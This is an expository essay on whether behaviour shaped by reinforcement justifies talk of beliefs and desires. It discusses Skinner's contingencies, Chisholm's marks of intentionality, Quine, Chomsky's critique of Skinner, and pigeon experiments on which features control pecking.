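# Propositional content and reinforcement: when behaviour shaped by reward warrants talk of beliefs and desires

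## What are that-clauses, intentional states and contingencies of reinforcement?

People routinely explain what someone does by what that person believes and wants. Psychologists who followed B. F. Skinner (1904–90) instead explained behaviour by the circumstances in which an organism acts and the consequences of its past acts. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how the two kinds of explanation relate, and in particular about when behaviour shaped by reward gives good grounds for talk of beliefs and desires. The example of one laboratory animal is enough to introduce most of the technical terms used in the dispute.

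A hungry rat sits in a chamber with a lever and a light. Pressing the lever releases a food pellet only while the light is on. After some sessions, the rat presses often when the light is on and hardly at all when it is off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* uses nearly the same case to introduce behavioural description. The light is a stimulus, the press is a response and the pellet is a reinforcer. Pellets followed earlier presses, and this history has made the rat more likely to press when it is hungry and the light is on. An onlooker with no training in psychology would probably say that the rat wants food and believes that pressing the lever while the light is on brings food.

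Suppose the pellet dispenser jams overnight, and in the morning the light comes on and the rat presses. The behavioural description is still correct, because the jam doesn't change the rat's history (though the rat will presumably press less as pressing keeps producing nothing). But if the rat believes that pressing brings food, its belief is now false. An onlooker who explains the press by belief and desire credits the rat with a view of how things are, which can be true or false, and a goal, which may or may not be met. Together these make sense of the press, because the desire is for food and the belief is about how to get it. People rely on this sort of connection when they predict everyday behaviour. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party, and anyone who knows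 this will expect Jay to stay away.

### Operant conditioning

Skinner's subject was operant conditioning, the kind of learning in which the consequences of a response change how often the organism repeats it. He analysed it into a stimulus, a response and a reinforcement, and he wanted every part stated: "All three terms must be specified", runs a line that the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 7* (2016) reprints. The consumer researcher Foxall (2023), in *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, writes this three-term contingency as

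$$S^D : R \rightarrow S^{r/p}$$

Here $S^D$ is the discriminative stimulus (the light), $R$ is the response (the press), and $S^{r/p}$ is a consequence that reinforces or punishes (for the rat, the pellet). The colon means "sets the occasion for" and the arrow means "has the consequence". A contingency of reinforcement is the relation among all three. If pellets dropped at random moments, the rat would still get food, but no contingency would link the food to pressing.

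The light counts as a discriminative stimulus because of what has happened in its presence. The University of Alberta's course notes *Stimulus Control* describe a pigeon whose pecks at a disk bring food when the disk is red and nothing when it is green, which makes red the discriminative stimulus for pecking. A discriminative stimulus marks the occasions on which a response has been rewarded, but it does not force the response the way a puff of air in the eye forces a blink.

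The analysis also needs to include hunger, because a rat that is full may ignore the lever whether or not the light is on. Foxall therefore puts a fourth term, the motivating operation, before the other three. A motivating operation is a condition, such as food deprivation, that strengthens the relation between the response and its consequence.

A reinforcer is a stimulus that raises the probability of the response it follows. Before Skinner, Edward Thorndike had proposed that behaviour with satisfying consequences tends to recur. "Satisfying" is subjective, and Skinner replaced it with a test an experimenter can carry out, as Macmillan's *Learning Through Operant Conditioning* recounts. The experimenter counts the rat's presses per minute before pellets depend on pressing, makes the pellets depend on pressing, and counts again. The pellets are reinforcers for this rat in this condition if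 the rate rises, but not if it stays flat, whatever their taste or food value and however eagerly the rat eats them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, food sometimes has no visible effect on the response rate of even a food-deprived animal, and the rate can depend instead on how well the animal remembers when or where the food appeared. Such difficulties led some behaviourists to revise their commitments. Skinner's radical behaviourism aimed to explain behaviour by contingencies of reinforcement, without appeal to beliefs and desires.

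### Propositions, that-clauses and attitudes

The onlooker's sentence can be shortened to "The rat believes that pressing the lever brings food." The words after "that" could stand alone as a sentence, and anyone who uttered it would be stating a proposition, which is something true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition. Galileo might have said "La terra si muove" where an English speaker says "The earth moves", and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both believe the same thing.

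The that-clause is the part of an ascription that gives the proposition. A propositional attitude is a state such as belief, desire, hope or fear, understood as a relation between a subject and a proposition. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell gave this view its classic form, though they never settled what propositions are. Frege placed them in a "third realm", neither physical nor psychological, while Russell had decided by 1918 that "obviously propositions are nothing". Philosophers still disagree about what propositions are, though they continue to use the term.

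A state's content is what it represents as being the case or as something to bring about. Different attitudes can have the same content, as when one person believes that it will rain, another hopes that it will and a third fears that it will. A belief that it will rain and a belief that it will snow are the same attitude and differ only in content.

Ordinary ascriptions of attitudes do not always contain a that-clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* counts "Jack believes what Jill said" as an ascription of an attitude. LibreTexts' *Propositional attitudes*, a semantics textbook chapter, includes an example with an infinitive, "Henry wants to marry a Catholic". "The rat wants food" has only a noun after the verb. Philosophers who treat desire as a propositional attitude expand it into something like "the rat wants it to be the case that it has food",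 though some philosophers doubt that every desire can be expanded this way. Even the encyclopedia's explanation of operant conditioning, in its entry on behaviourism, uses a that-clause when it describes the animals as learning that pressing the lever causes food to appear.

### Direction of fit

A belief and a desire can have the same content. A rat might believe that there is a pellet in the tray, or it might want there to be one. If the tray is empty, the belief is false and the rat should give it up. The desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken, and a pellet in the tray would satisfy it.

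Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, and they usually explain it with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists might match word for word, but they differ in what happens when a list doesn't match the basket. As Thompson (1998) puts it in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, the detective alters his list, while the shopper alters what is in the basket. Belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, like the detective's list, and desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit, like the shopper's.

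We can also state the difference without the metaphor, by giving the conditions under which each state succeeds. A belief is true if and only if the world is as the subject believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be as the subject desires. Suspecting and expecting are like belief in this respect, while wishing and hoping are like desire. Philosophers dispute whether direction of fit can do more than illustrate the contrast. Sobel and Copp (2001) reject it as an account of what the two states are in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*.

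A second mark of desire is its connection with action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, the most widely held theory is action-based, and a simple version of it identifies a desire with a disposition to act. Because people can have a disposition without acting on it, the theory rightly allows for desires they don't act on. Janet, for example, may crave a yellow mango even when she has none in the house and is unwilling to go shopping.

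### Two beliefs about one planet

Philosophers often describe beliefs as "individuated by content", meaning that the proposition believed determines which belief it is, and so whether two beliefs are the same. The object a belief is about is not enough to identify it, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* shows. Ava sees a planet shining and knows that it is called Hesperus. She has also heard the name Phosphorus, but wrongly thinks it belongs to a different planet, one she cannot see at the moment. Both names refer to Venus. "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" is true, but "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" is false. The two beliefs are therefore different, even though both attribute the same property to the same planet.

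Frege explained this by saying that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The reference is the planet, and the sense is the way the name presents it. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" differ in sense, so the two that-clauses give different propositions, and Ava can rationally accept one without the other. Defenders of the theory of direct reference reject this explanation. They hold that a name contributes the object itself to the proposition, which makes it hard to see how the two propositions could differ, so they have to account for Ava in some other way.

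An experimenter can identify the stimuli and reinforcers in a rat's chamber without using that-clauses. A light counts as a particular stimulus because of its physical features and its place in the rat's history, and a pellet counts as a reinforcer because of its effect on lever pressing.

### Intentionality and intensionality

Intentionality, with a t, is aboutness. A belief about the weather in South Bend, Indiana, is about South Bend (an example from Speaks (2007), *Intentionality*). The lines on a street map of the town are also about it, in their way. The name "Zeus" has intentionality too, because it purports to be about someone, even though it has no bearer. An intentional state is a mental state that is about something. The term descends from medieval logic and ultimately from the Latin *tendere*. Its modern use began in 1874 with Franz Brentano, who held that all and only mental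 phenomena have intentionality. An intention to do something is just one kind of intentional state, so "intentional" here does not mean "on purpose". If the rat has a belief about the lever, that belief is an intentional state whether or not the rat ever intends anything.

Intensionality, with an s, is a feature of positions in sentences. A position is an intensional, or opaque, context if replacing the word or phrase there with another that refers to the same thing can make a true sentence false. It is an extensional, or transparent, context if such a swap never changes the truth value. Foxall (2014), in *Cognitive requirements of competing neuro-behavioral decision systems*, uses Mars as an example. If "That planet is Mars" is true, then "That planet is the fourth from the sun" is also true. But "John believes that that planet is Mars" may be true while "John believes that that planet is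 the fourth from the sun" is false, since John may not know the order of the planets. The position inside the that-clause is therefore intensional.

Suppose the lever is the oldest object in the laboratory. If the rat pressed the lever, it pressed the oldest object in the laboratory. But if the rat believes that pressing the lever brings food, it need not believe that pressing the oldest object in the laboratory brings food.

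In opaque contexts, we also usually can't infer that the thing mentioned exists. If Cleopatra kissed Caesar, there was someone she kissed. But John can believe that angels have wings whether or not there are any angels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intentionality points out that we therefore can't infer from his belief that something exists for it to be about.

People easily confuse "intentional" with "intensional" because sentences that ascribe beliefs typically contain opaque contexts, a fact that Roderick Chisholm and W. V. Quine relied on heavily. Even specialists make the mistake. Foxall's paper has "intensional inexistence" where Brentano's phrase was "intentional inexistence". But aboutness and opacity can each occur without the other. "The thick blue line on my map represents the St. Joseph River" ascribes aboutness to a line, but Speaks finds no opaque context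 in it, because the sentence stays true if any other name of the river is used. To show opacity without aboutness, he borrows two terms from Quine, "cordate" for a creature with a heart and "renate" for a creature with kidneys, on the assumption that exactly the same animals are both. "Mammals have a greater chance of heart failure than flatworms because they are cordates" seems true. The same sentence with "renates" in place of "cordates" seems false, although it ascribes no mental state to anything.

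## How does the argument from that-clauses run?

The argument has its roots in Brentano's thesis that all and only mental phenomena have intentionality, which gave him a way to tell the subject matter of psychology from that of physical science. ("Inexistence" in his phrase "intentional inexistence" means existing in the mental act, not failing to exist.)

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that physical science can neither absorb nor replace psychology. Moran (1996), in *Brentano's Thesis*, argues more cautiously that Brentano never claimed that mental events are irreducible to physical ones, or that intentionality relates people to propositions. On his reading, intentionality was just the best of several criteria for initially identifying mental phenomena. Both readings could be right, since a science might resist reduction even if every event it studies is physical. But Fréchette,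 in *Brentano's Thesis (Revisited)*, traces the emphasis on irreducibility largely to Chisholm, who wrote some eighty years after Brentano.

### Chisholm's three marks

Chisholm turned Brentano's proposal into a claim about sentences. In *Sentences About Believing* (1956) he criticised several attempts to define "believe" in other terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* singles it out among the works that made Brentano familiar to American philosophers. Later writers usually cite the argument he gave in *Perceiving* (1957). Chisholm pointed out that Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there weren't any, but could not sit in his tub unless there was a tub. He gave three marks for recognising sentences of the "looks for" kind, and a sentence with any of them counts as intentional.

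One mark concerns existence. A simple sentence containing a name or description is intentional if neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing named or described exists, or that it doesn't. "The rat believes that a pellet is in the tray" has this mark, because it could be true or false whether or not there is a pellet. "The pellet reinforced pressing" lacks it, because it implies that there was a pellet.

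A sentence with an embedded clause has another mark of intentionality if neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false. "The rat believes that pressing brings food" has this mark, since the rat may believe it while the dispenser is jammed, or fail to believe it while the dispenser works. "The pellet reinforced pressing" lacks the mark because it has no embedded clause. Rewording it as "The fact that a pellet followed the press made pressing more frequent" adds a clause, but the new sentence implies that a pellet did follow the press, so it also lacks the mark. Because of the condition on denials, Chisholm did not count sentences about ability as intentional. "He is able to visit India" doesn't imply that he will go, but "He is not able to visit India" implies that he won't.

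The remaining mark is opacity. Most Americans knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but they did not know in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. The rat's belief about the lever has this mark too, as the example of the oldest object in the laboratory showed. "The pellet reinforced pressing" lacks it. If the pellet was the last one from the bag, then the last pellet from the bag reinforced pressing. (Whether terms such as "stimulus" and "reinforcer" always behave this well is a further question.)

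The marks do not always occur together. "The rat knows that pressing brings food" implies that pressing does bring food, so the sentence is intentional only because it is opaque.

Chisholm used these marks to restate Brentano's thesis in two parts. First, we never need intentional sentences to describe what is not psychological. Second, to describe believing, wanting and the like, we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we don't need for anything else. He added the part about special terms because someone could avoid the intentional sentence "He takes it to be a deer" by saying "His perceptual environment is deer-inclusive". "Deer-inclusive" is such a term, since we don't need it to describe anything that is not psychological.

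The word "need" also matters, because we can do without some intentional sentences. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" is intentional by Chisholm's criteria, but we can replace it with a sentence about which keys produce which slip. Chisholm doubted that anyone could do the same for sentences about human belief. But he allowed that we might be able to describe some simple "expectancies" of infants and animals in terms of reinforcement or frustration, so his thesis may not cover a rat in a chamber.

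### Oedipus and Jocasta

*Intentional Behaviorism Revisited* (Foxall, 2008) applies the point to behaviourism using a sentence from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Oedipus intentionally married Jocasta, who was his mother, but he married his mother "quite unwittingly", not intentionally.

Oedipus married Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, so Oedipus married his mother. Adding "intentionally" makes the inference fail, because Oedipus intentionally married Jocasta but did not intentionally marry his mother. Opacity is the only one of Chisholm's marks that "Oedipus intentionally married Jocasta" has, since the sentence implies that Jocasta existed and that Oedipus married her. The sentence has no that-clause, so a single adverb can be enough to create an opaque context.

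Oedipus married Jocasta and married his mother in the same wedding, so a reader can't tell from a transparent report of it which of these he meant to do. According to Foxall, nobody can put Mele's sentence into transparent terms without adding information, although it is easy to put it into other intentional terms, such as what Oedipus wanted or believed. It might be clearer to say that the transparent version loses information about how Oedipus thought of his bride. Foxall concludes that the difference between cognitive and behaviourist explanations is "linguistic rather than ontological". Psychologists who use them describe behaviour differently, but this does not by itself mean that they disagree about what exists.

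### The argument in steps

We can now set the argument out in full, with a last step that Foxall doesn't take but that readers may find tempting:

1. The content of a belief determines which belief it is.
2. Events and their effects on behaviour determine which contingency of reinforcement a contingency is.
3. So sentences that ascribe beliefs are opaque, and sentences that state contingencies are transparent.
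4. So no sentence of either kind translates a sentence of the other.
5. So an animal whose behaviour we can describe by contingencies has no beliefs or desires behind that behaviour.

The opacity of belief sentences follows from step 1 only if we also assume that two different propositions can attribute the same property to the same object. Defenders of direct reference could accept step 1 and expect no opacity, since on their theory Ava's two beliefs about Venus seem to have the same content. It is safer to rest step 3 on cases like Eisenhower's, where substitution seems to turn a truth into a falsehood.

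Even so, some belief sentences are transparent. Quine's *Pursuit of Truth* (1990) contrasts Ralph's belief that there are spies, which everyone shares, with a belief he has about some particular person, that this person is a spy. Philosophers call the second belief *de re*, meaning "about the thing". If the rat believes *de re* of the lever that it brings food, and the lever is the oldest object in the laboratory, then the rat believes of the oldest object in the laboratory that it brings food.

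Quine thought *de re* reports too irregular for science. Suppose Ralph suspects a man he has seen lurking near a sensitive installation, and also thinks Bernard J. Ortcutt is an upstanding citizen, without realising that they are the same man. Quine thought it unfair to Ralph, at best, to report that he both suspects Ortcutt and thinks him innocent. But people make *de re* reports all the time and many seem true, so step 3 needs to be restricted to *de dicto* reports, which describe how the believer thinks of the object.

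Animals raise a further doubt about step 3. Suppes (1969), in *Behaviorism*, considered a dog that salivates at a bell and suggested that the bell's ringing just is certain sound waves reaching the dog's ears. He saw no difficulty in saying that if the dog believes the ringing is a sign of food, it believes the sound waves are a sign of food. He attributed this to the dog's lack of language.

This conclusion seems hasty. A dog might know someone by smell and also by sight without connecting the two, and so wag its tail at the scent in the dark but growl at the figure in the window. We would naturally say that the dog expects food from the person it smells but not from the person it sees, even though they are the same person. If so, a creature without language can give grounds for opaque reports.

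The transparency of contingency sentences is easier to defend. If the arrival of a pellet made pressing more frequent, that remains true whatever the pellet is called.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. The sentence about the cash register is opaque, yet Chisholm himself gave a transparent substitute for it, so opacity does not rule out translation. Quine also had a general method for removing opacity. He treated "that" as an opening quotation mark, so that Tom's belief relates Tom to a sentence, which we can spell out letter by letter. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are different strings of letters, so we no longer have two names for one thing to swap in that position. But this method doesn't help us describe belief in terms of behaviour, because the translation still contains the verb "believes".

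Chisholm's better support for step 4 is the failure of particular attempts to define belief in terms of words, signs or expectations. He argued that each attempt either gave wrong results or brought back an intentional term. These failures give us reason to think that translation is impossible, but they don't prove it, and Chisholm claimed only "some justification" until someone carried out such a programme.

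Step 5 does not follow, even if we grant all the earlier steps. The sentence "Oedipus married Jocasta" does not mention what Oedipus believed, but he still had beliefs. Suppes remarked, for another purpose, that a physicist who studies a magnet ignores the shadow it casts on the bench. The shadow is still there, even though the physicist's report omits it.

Stressing that the missing description is untranslatable doesn't help either, because an untranslatable description may be dropped or kept. Newtonian mechanics has no equivalent for Aristotle's distinction between natural and violent motion, and physicists did without the distinction. A chemical analysis of a banknote has no equivalent for "worth ten pounds", but no one concludes that the note is worthless.

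The converse inference is no better. Dutra (2003), in *Propositional Attitudes, Intentionality, and Lawful Behaviors*, recounts an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who counted an event as mental if someone picks it out with a mental term. By this criterion, even a collision of two stars counts as a mental event if we describe it as the event that occurred when Jones noticed his pencil rolling, yet we would not say that the stars have beliefs. Steps 1 to 4 therefore support at most a claim about two vocabularies and leave open whether the rat has beliefs.

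A behaviourist could repair step 5 by adding the premises that contingencies fully explain the rat's pressing and that we should not ascribe states that add nothing to an explanation. The repaired argument is valid and worth taking seriously, but it no longer relies on that-clauses. It depends instead on whether contingencies fully explain the pressing, which depends on how animals behave.

### Is opacity a mark of the mental?

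Brentano took intentionality to be both necessary and sufficient for mentality. Opacity is neither.

The sentence about cordates and renates has already shown that opacity isn't sufficient for a sentence to be about someone's mind. Sentences about necessity confirm this, because they are opaque too. It is necessary that eight is greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets, but it isn't necessary that the number of planets is greater than seven. (Suppes and Quine both used nine, because astronomers then counted Pluto as a planet.)

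Chisholm's test for embedded clauses excludes sentences about necessity, since whatever is necessary is true, but sentences about chance pass it. Suppose a random device in the dispenser gives each press a one-in-two chance of releasing a pellet. Neither "There is a one-in-two chance that the next press will release a pellet" nor its denial implies that a pellet will come, or that it won't. Chisholm could fairly reply that we don't need the embedded clause to describe the device. But his argument would then depend on the claim about what we need rather than on the marks, and that claim is much harder to establish.

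Place (1996) discusses a similar problem about dispositions. A glass can be disposed to break even if it never does, much as a horse can want food that never arrives. Place considers the possibility that Brentano's "inexistence" and other traditional marks distinguish dispositions in general rather than minds in particular.

Opacity isn't necessary either, because some reports of seeing are transparent. If the rat saw the lever, and the lever is the oldest object in the laboratory, then there was a lever and the rat saw the oldest object in the laboratory. The report has none of Chisholm's marks, yet seeing is as mental as believing. "The rat saw that the lever was down" is opaque, because it can be true even if the rat did not see that the oldest object in the laboratory was down.

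Quine tried to bring the two kinds of report together. In *Pursuit of Truth* he suggests that we say "Tom perceives the bowl" rather than "Tom perceives the front half of the bowl" because "Bowl" is what we imagine ourselves saying in Tom's place. This may explain why we choose one noun over another, but it doesn't make the report opaque. The dissertation *Chisholm on Intentionality* surveys Chisholm's many attempts at a criterion and finds none adequate.

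### Opposite conclusions from irreducibility

Chisholm took the failure of translation to show that the mental is distinctive, since we need a kind of language for belief that we need for nothing else. In 1960 Quine agreed that translation fails, writing, as Foxall quotes him, that "there is no breaking out of the intentional vocabulary". But Quine concluded that intentional idioms are baseless and that a science of intention would be empty. He accepted that-clauses in daily life, but in an account of the ultimate structure of reality he would allow only direct quotation and the physical make-up and behaviour of organisms.

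Quine had two reasons for this. First, he regarded ascribing beliefs as a kind of acting, in which the speaker imagines being in someone else's position, even a mouse's, and reports what he or she would say there. There is no strict standard for doing this correctly. Second, he held that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers of a language are disposed to say and still disagree with each other, and that no further fact makes one of them right. Anyone who ascribes a definite belief to a foreign speaker assumes there is such a fact.

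Quine and Chisholm therefore agree that translation fails but disagree about what its failure shows. Chisholm needs the premise that sentences about belief are often literally true, while Quine needs the premise that a question about meaning has no answer if all our dispositions to speak leave it open. Both premises are controversial, and neither follows from the failure of translation. Foxall rejects Quine's advice for psychology because he thinks behaviourists cannot ultimately do without intentional language.

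Suppes thought the issue irrelevant to behavioural science. He argued that a new theory does not have to define the terms of older ones, and that theorists had made good progress in measuring degrees of belief without worrying about Brentano. His example was the finding that people who bet tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones, which he thought "obviously does not depend in any way on intentional notions". He is right that research can go ahead without a definition, but the example is badly chosen, because someone who underestimates a probability has a mistaken estimate of it. To avoid intentional notions, Suppes would have to report only the odds that people accept.

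Quine later softened his own view. In *Pursuit of Truth*, he describes Martha teaching Tom to say "It's raining". She encourages him when she sees that he is noticing the rain, so her teaching depends on at least a tacit grasp of "Tom perceives that it's raining". Quine inferred that such talk is about as old as language, and he now called it "indispensable both to the social sciences and to our everyday dealings". Each of Tom's perceptions of rain is an event in his nervous system. These events differ from one another, and other people's differ even more, so no neurological description would cover everything that the clause "that it's raining" covers. Quine accepted Davidson's "anomalous monism", the view that every mental event is a physical event but some of our ways of grouping physical events are irreducibly mental.

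Dutra reads this as giving up the view that the language of science is reducible to a purely extensional (transparent) one, which is at least an overstatement. Quine held that *de dicto* reports of belief fit into ordinary extensional logic if that-clauses are treated as quotations, and that these reports remain odd only because their predicates do not connect with the concepts and causal laws of natural science. By 1990, then, he had separated irreducibility from opacity, which the argument from that-clauses conflates. He also thought that creatures without language can have beliefs. He wrote that a cat can believe "A mouse is in there", although the words belong to whoever ascribes the belief.

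## Are "stimulus" and "reinforcer" free of content?

The argument from that-clauses also depends on the claim that sentences about contingencies are transparent. The claim is easy to defend for sentences that only report particular events, such as the arrival of a pellet. But to call something a discriminative stimulus in Skinner's sense, we also have to pick out a feature of the situation, and to call something a reinforcer, we have to pick out a kind of response that it strengthens. If we could choose the right feature or kind only by asking how the animal takes its situation, these terms would depend on content too, and the contrast with belief and desire would be lost.

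### Chomsky's review of *Verbal Behavior*

The best-known charge of this sort comes from the linguist Chomsky (1959), in a review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957), a book that extends the analysis of lever pressing to speech. Chomsky began by arguing that "stimulus" and "response" cause problems whether they are defined broadly or narrowly. On the broad definitions, a stimulus is any physical event the organism can react to and a response is anything it does, but nobody has shown that behaviour in this sense follows laws. The narrow definitions include only the stimuli and responses that experiments have shown to be lawfully related. Behaviour is then lawful by definition, but most of what an animal does no longer counts as behaviour. Skinner had chosen the narrow definitions in 1938, and Chomsky accused him of abandoning them when he turned to speech.

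Skinner held that when a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky asked what Skinner would say if the viewer had said "Tilted", "Hanging too low" or "Clashes with the wallpaper" instead. Skinner could only answer that a different property of the painting controlled each remark. A painting has as many properties as we have descriptions for it, so some property will always fit. Chomsky wrote that "we identify the stimulus when we hear the response", and he concluded that Skinner had moved stimuli out of the physical world and into the organism.

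This conclusion is too strong. The painting was tilted before anyone remarked on it, and the tilt is a physical property. But which of the painting's many properties affects what a viewer says depends on the viewer. Someone who names that property only after hearing her has predicted nothing, and most of us would describe the tilt's effect on her remark by saying that she noticed it.

Chomsky's examples of absent stimuli are a stronger objection. Skinner described a proper name as a response under the control of a specific person or thing, but Chomsky had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever meeting the man or seeing the city. Skinner also wrote that an envoy who returns and reports on events abroad is under "remote stimulus control". Chomsky took "control" in such passages to be a misleading paraphrase of "refer" or "denote". He seems right, and a word's reference to an absent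 city is a clear case of aboutness.

Behaviour analysts have disputed the review ever since. Palmer complains in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (2006) that Chomsky refuses to acknowledge the review's errors. Virués-Ortega concedes in *The Case Against B. F. Skinner 45 years Later* (2006) that the many published replies have had very little effect, and adds that Chomsky has not answered them in detail. Place, though he defended Skinner's project, granted in *Skinner's Verbal Behavior I* (1981) that Chomsky had rightly found at least one major flaw in the book.

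In the review, however, Chomsky mostly didn't object to Skinner's use of these terms in the laboratory. He called them "relatively well defined" for lever pressing, and he thought it perfectly reasonable for an experimenter to decide to count each recorded press as one response. His objection therefore applies to the rat in the chamber only if the same problem arises there.

### One jump under two descriptions

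The philosopher Charles Taylor raised this problem about laboratory animals in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), using the example of a rat. Suppose the rat has to leap from a stand to one of two doors, and the food is always behind the white door, which is always on the right. After some training, the rat leaps to the correct door every time. Did the food reinforce jumping right or jumping to white?

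Each of the rat's rewarded leaps was both a jump to the right and a jump to the white door. A reinforcer makes a response more frequent, and only a kind of response can become more frequent, since a single leap happens once. So anyone who states what the food reinforced has to choose a kind, and the training gives no reason to prefer one to the other, because both became more frequent together. An onlooker who talks of belief faces a parallel choice, since the rat may believe that the food is on the right or that it is behind the white door.

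George Reynolds studied a similar ambiguity with two pigeons in "Attention in the Pigeon" (1961), an experiment that Vila and Monroy describe in detail in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años* (2015). The birds pecked a key that showed either a white triangle on a red background or a white circle on a green background, for three minutes at a time. Pecking at the triangle on red produced food on a variable-interval schedule, in which food became available at irregular times, every three minutes on average, and the next peck released it. Pecking at the circle on green never produced food.

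After six sessions, Reynolds tested the birds without giving them food. He showed the triangle and the circle on a black background, and red and green with no figure. One bird pecked mostly at the triangle and the other mostly at red. Both pecked little at the circle or green. Vila and Monroy give the second bird's rate as zero for both figures, so the triangle on its own had no more effect on that bird than the circle.

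Reynolds had arranged the same contingency for both birds. If pigeons have beliefs, one presumably believed that pecking brings food when the key shows a triangle, and the other that pecking brings food when the key is red. Both beliefs would have been true throughout training. So even a full description of the contingency would not determine which belief to ascribe to which bird.

It would not determine which feature controlled the pecking either. Reynolds said that an organism attends to a feature if changing or removing only that feature changes its behaviour. In a second experiment, he gave food for pecking at triangles when a lamp beside the key was green, and for pecking at red when the lamp was yellow. Pecking then followed colour only while the yellow lamp was on, so an experimenter can sometimes control which feature a bird responds to.

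Vila and Monroy adapted the first experiment for four psychology students, who had to escape from a collapsing Maya temple on a computer screen. The exit was hidden in the right angle of a triangle, next to a purple glyph. The glyphs guided all four students' searches more than the triangle did. In a second experiment, Vila and Monroy changed a physical property of the glyphs, and the triangle then had more influence. Which feature guides the search seems to depend partly on how the features look, not only on which of them lead to reward.

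### Can tests with separated features settle the matter?

A behaviourist can reply that Reynolds settled the question without mentioning content. We could test Taylor's rat in the same way by moving the white door to the left. If the rat jumps left, white controls its jumping, and if it still jumps right, position does. This also answers Chomsky's complaint, at least for cases like these, because the experimenter identifies the controlling feature from some of the animal's responses and can then predict others. For example, the bird that pecked at red should also peck at a circle on a red background.

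A later experiment showed that this last prediction was only partly right. Vila and Monroy report that the pigeons trained by Kendall and Mills (1979) pecked more at the rewarded colour than at the rewarded shape. When the experimenters put the unrewarded shape on the rewarded colour, the birds pecked less. Shape therefore affected their behaviour, although testing each feature alone might have suggested that they ignored it.

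Wilkie and Masson's *Attention in the pigeon* (1976) found something similar after training pigeons on Reynolds's two compounds. Colour dominated when they presented the elements separately without food. They then measured how quickly the birds learnt a new discrimination with each element. Vila and Monroy report that, on this measure, both the figure and the colour could control pecking. A test of what makes a bird peck can therefore miss some of what the bird has learnt. Since colour usually dominated in these later studies, the even split between Reynolds's two birds may also have been partly luck.

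*Focused and distributed* (Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman, 2026) provides better evidence that animals can master the same task in different ways. Six pigeons learned to sort rings of five coloured circles into two categories by pecking one of two buttons. One circle in each ring always had a colour from the correct category. Of the other four, three had colours from the correct category and one from the other category. A bird could sort perfectly by using the reliable circle, or by ignoring it and going with the majority of the other four. All six birds reached 90 per cent correct in both categories, the fastest two in 5 days and the slowest in 36.

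In the final tests, the birds averaged 80 per cent correct when only the reliable circle was present and 58 per cent when only the other four were. But these averages conceal large differences between birds. To estimate how far each bird relied on each circle, Castro and colleagues fitted a model in which a bird stores the training examples and classifies a new one by its similarity to them. The model gives each circle $m$ a weight $w_m$, and the five weights add up to 1. The researchers then calculated how evenly each bird spread its weights, on a scale we can write as

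$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} w_m \log w_m$$

$H$ is 0 if one circle has all the weight and 1 if all five have equal weight. One bird scored 0 and relied entirely on the reliable circle. Another scored 0.22, and the remaining four scored between 0.49 and 0.87. It would be misleading to say that a bird near 0.87 believes that one particular circle shows which button to peck, and equally misleading to say that one particular circle controls its choices. So this bird is a problem for both vocabularies, at least in their simplest form.

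The tests may also have changed what the birds relied on. Two of the pigeons never pecked at the reliable circle in the first days of training, and they did very badly when it first appeared alone. After those early tests they began to peck at it, and by the last of the intermediate tests both chose correctly every time it appeared alone. Castro and colleagues suspect that the test trials themselves were crucial, even though they had tried to avoid teaching the birds anything by rewarding every choice on those trials. (An early score can't tell us much by itself, since each test session had only four trials with the reliable circle alone.)

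A behaviourist can try to meet these practical difficulties with more birds and better tests, but there is also a difficulty of principle, because some features are never presented separately. Suppose Reynolds had trained his pigeons but never run the test. The two birds' training records might have been identical, yet a behaviourist would presumably still want to say that red controlled one bird's pecking and the triangle controlled the other's. That claim is reasonable, but it is about what each bird would have done if it had seen red alone or the triangle alone, which neither ever did.

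Other features always occur together, so no test could separate them. For example, a closed figure made of straight lines has three sides exactly when it has the fewest sides possible, so no experimenter could show a pigeon one feature without the other. A schoolchild might still believe that a figure has three sides without believing that it has the fewest possible. We could learn this from what she says and how she reasons, but not by changing the figure on a key. In the pigeon's case there may be no such difference to discover, and a behaviourist could readily accept that. But people's beliefs can differ in content even when no test could separate the features they are about.

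*This or not that*, a study of rats trained with odours, explains another way in which discriminations can be ambiguous. An animal that sees a red sample and then picks red rather than green may have learnt to choose red or to reject green. This ambiguity, at least, can be tested, and the researchers did so by replacing one of the choices with a blank to see which relation controlled the response.

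### Classes that include possible cases

Claims about what an animal would do are built into Skinner's vocabulary. The behaviour analyst Jay Moore pointed this out to Place, who agreed in a note he added to his paper in 1999. Behaviour analysts group stimuli and responses into classes. A stimulus class includes future stimuli that would have the same effect as past ones, and a response class includes responses the animal has not yet made but might make from the same disposition.

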